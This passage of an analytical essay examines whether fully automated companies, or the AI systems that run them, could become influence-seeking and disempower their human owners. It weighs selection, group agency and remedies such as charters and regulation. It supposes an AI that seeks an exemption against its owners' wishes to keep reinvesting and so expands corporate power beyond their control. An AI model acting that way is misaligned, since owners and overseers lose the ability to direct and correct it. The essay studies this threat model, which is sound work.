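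Selection can produce something new when firms copy one another and make changes. Suppose one company adopts a charter that makes it hard for shareholders to withdraw money, and this helps it grow faster. Its rivals adopt similar charters, and one of them adds a clause that makes the charter hard to amend. After enough rounds of this, the largest companies could be ones whose owners can't get their money out, although nobody set out to create them. These companies would be influence-seeking patterns, because they would keep and expand their influence at their owners' expense.

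Hendrycks gives a more precise version of Lewontin's conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which natural selection favours a trait only if the trait helps cause success. Ignoring shareholders helps the companies with restrictive charters grow, so selection favours it. Wanting growth for its own sake doesn't help a company that would have reinvested everything anyway. Like the hospital's two negotiating systems, companies with different motives do equally well if they behave the same way. The motive starts to matter when owners ask for their money and one company pays while another avoids paying.

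Even then, selection needn't favour power-seeking. Hendrycks points out that elephants evolved to be much smaller and less powerful in places without predators, and that an agent may spread its traits better by giving resources to others like it. A business model could similarly spread through thousands of small franchises that never control much. Critch's claim that pure acquirers tend to win is therefore too general, because it depends on whether competition rewards holding resources or some other way of spreading.

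### A company that reinvests everything

Suppose the automated battery company earns 10% a year on its assets, as its rivals do, and all of them reinvest everything. If the company paid half its profits to its owners, it would grow by 5% a year. It would be half the size of a rival after

ln(2) / ln(1.10 / 1.05) ≈ 15 years

In that time the company would have doubled in size and paid 15 years of dividends, which most owners would consider a success. But if the directors fear that a larger rival will buy it or undercut its prices, they may reinvest everything for another year, and every year after that.

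A company's accounts would look the same under two different explanations of why it keeps its money instead of paying dividends. On one, the directors want dividends and the AI that runs the company is trying to help them, but both think that paying now would ruin the business, so no influence-seeker is involved. On the other, something in the company keeps the money to preserve the company's power.

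A change in the law could show which reading is right. Suppose the government bars companies in this industry from reinvesting more than half their profits, but exempts any company that asks. The battery company's rivals all decline the exemption and start paying dividends. If the battery company does the same, incentives were enough to explain its behaviour. If it asks for the exemption against its owners' wishes, they can replace its AI with one they have good reason to trust. If the company then pays dividends, the old AI was probably the influence-seeker. The company might still refuse, because its charter requires the new AI to protect market share and can be amended only by directors whose pay depends on the company's size. In that case the organisation is the influence-seeker, and the new AI is obediently carrying out its charter.

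Companies' reactions to the law could be informative even before it passed. In Critch's story, every company's board wishes the others would slow down. Such boards should welcome a law that slows everyone down, unless they doubt it will bind their rivals. If a company spends heavily to defeat a law that would apply to everyone, someone or something inside it probably benefits from the race.

### Whether "agent" adds anything to "incentives"

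Saying that a company seeks influence may only be a dramatic way of saying that it pays its managers to make it grow. Moen (2023) argues in *Eliminating Group Agency* that talk of group agents hides the people who manoeuvre for control of a group. Ben, the director who thinks the new factories won't be profitable, sees that an honest vote will lead the company to reinvest everything, so he votes that its rivals aren't reinvesting, although he believes they are. Chloe votes the same way, so the company pays dividends and officially holds a view of its rivals that two of its three directors think is false.

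An observer who treated the company as a single agent weighing evidence would not have predicted this, but someone who knew what Ben wanted might have. In another paper, on how such strategies lead groups to form false beliefs, Moen concludes that treating groups as agents won't help to explain or predict their behaviour. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), some philosophers raise a related doubt about moral responsibility. They hold that collectives may have "aggregated agency but never conglomerated agency", roughly meaning that the members' agency can add up but doesn't create a further agent.

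List replies that the social sciences can't do without group agents. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union the same way during the Cold War. If the best available explanation of a group's behaviour treats it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as the success of physics gives us a reason to believe in gravity. The argument doesn't cover groups whose behaviour we can explain equally well through their members.

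Removing an incentive can help show whether an organisation seeks influence because of its managers' incentives or because it has a goal of its own. If managers expand a company only to earn a bonus, they should stop when the owners abolish the bonus. If the company has its own goal, it should find another way to expand, even after most of its managers have left. Continued expansion after a change of staff isn't enough to show that the company has such a goal, because the new managers may face the same incentives as the old ones.

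This dispute matters more once a company no longer has any people in it. If Moen is right, what looks like a group agent is always a set of individuals competing for control. In a fully automated company, those individuals would be AI systems, so the story would need the agentic premise unless human owners were the ones competing and kept the power for themselves. If List is right, obedient AI systems could each follow the company's procedures and together carry out a policy that few or none of them would have chosen alone, much as the voting rule produced a policy that two of the three directors opposed.

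That would be the kind of distributed agent Christiano asked Critch to describe. Such an agent is more plausible inside a single company, which has rules for turning many judgements into one decision, than across a whole production web, because competing firms share no such rules unless they agree on some.

### Retraining, charters and competition

If the influence-seeker is an AI system, the remedy is to change how developers train and test it. If the influence-seeker is the organisation, that won't help, and it could do harm, because an AI that follows a bad charter more faithfully makes the organisation more effective at pursuing it. The owners would instead need a charter they can amend and the right to withdraw money and dismiss directors. In a state, elections and courts would have to provide similar control.

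If incentives alone are responsible, the remedy is to change what competition rewards. Critch wanted boards to agree to slow down together, but noted that antitrust law can get in the way of agreements between competitors, so governments would probably have to be involved. Hendrycks observes that regulations can influence which car designs succeed, and they could do the same for company charters. A law requiring regular payments to shareholders would put companies whose charters block those payments at a disadvantage.

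*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents called the A-corp, considers the objection that such companies would hasten gradual disempowerment. Part of its answer is that some remedies have to be political, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit thinks people need, in addition to their own AI representatives, something like a state "aligned with empowering its citizens". A commenter on his post proposed a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI that debates under fixed rules.

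But Kulveit counts states among the superagents, and a government that can restrain every company would also be the hardest organisation for people to restrain. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) finds a similar problem in plans to control AI agents by building legal rules into them. Corporations have influenced the laws that govern them, and AI agents could do the same, especially if they gained the right to form their own organisations. It would then become "dizzyingly circular" to steer them with rules they helped to write.

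Companies have helped write many laws that voters later changed, so this circularity need not prevent reform. But voters could change those laws partly because governments and companies needed their taxes and work. Charters and constitutions will be much easier to rewrite while governments and companies still need them.
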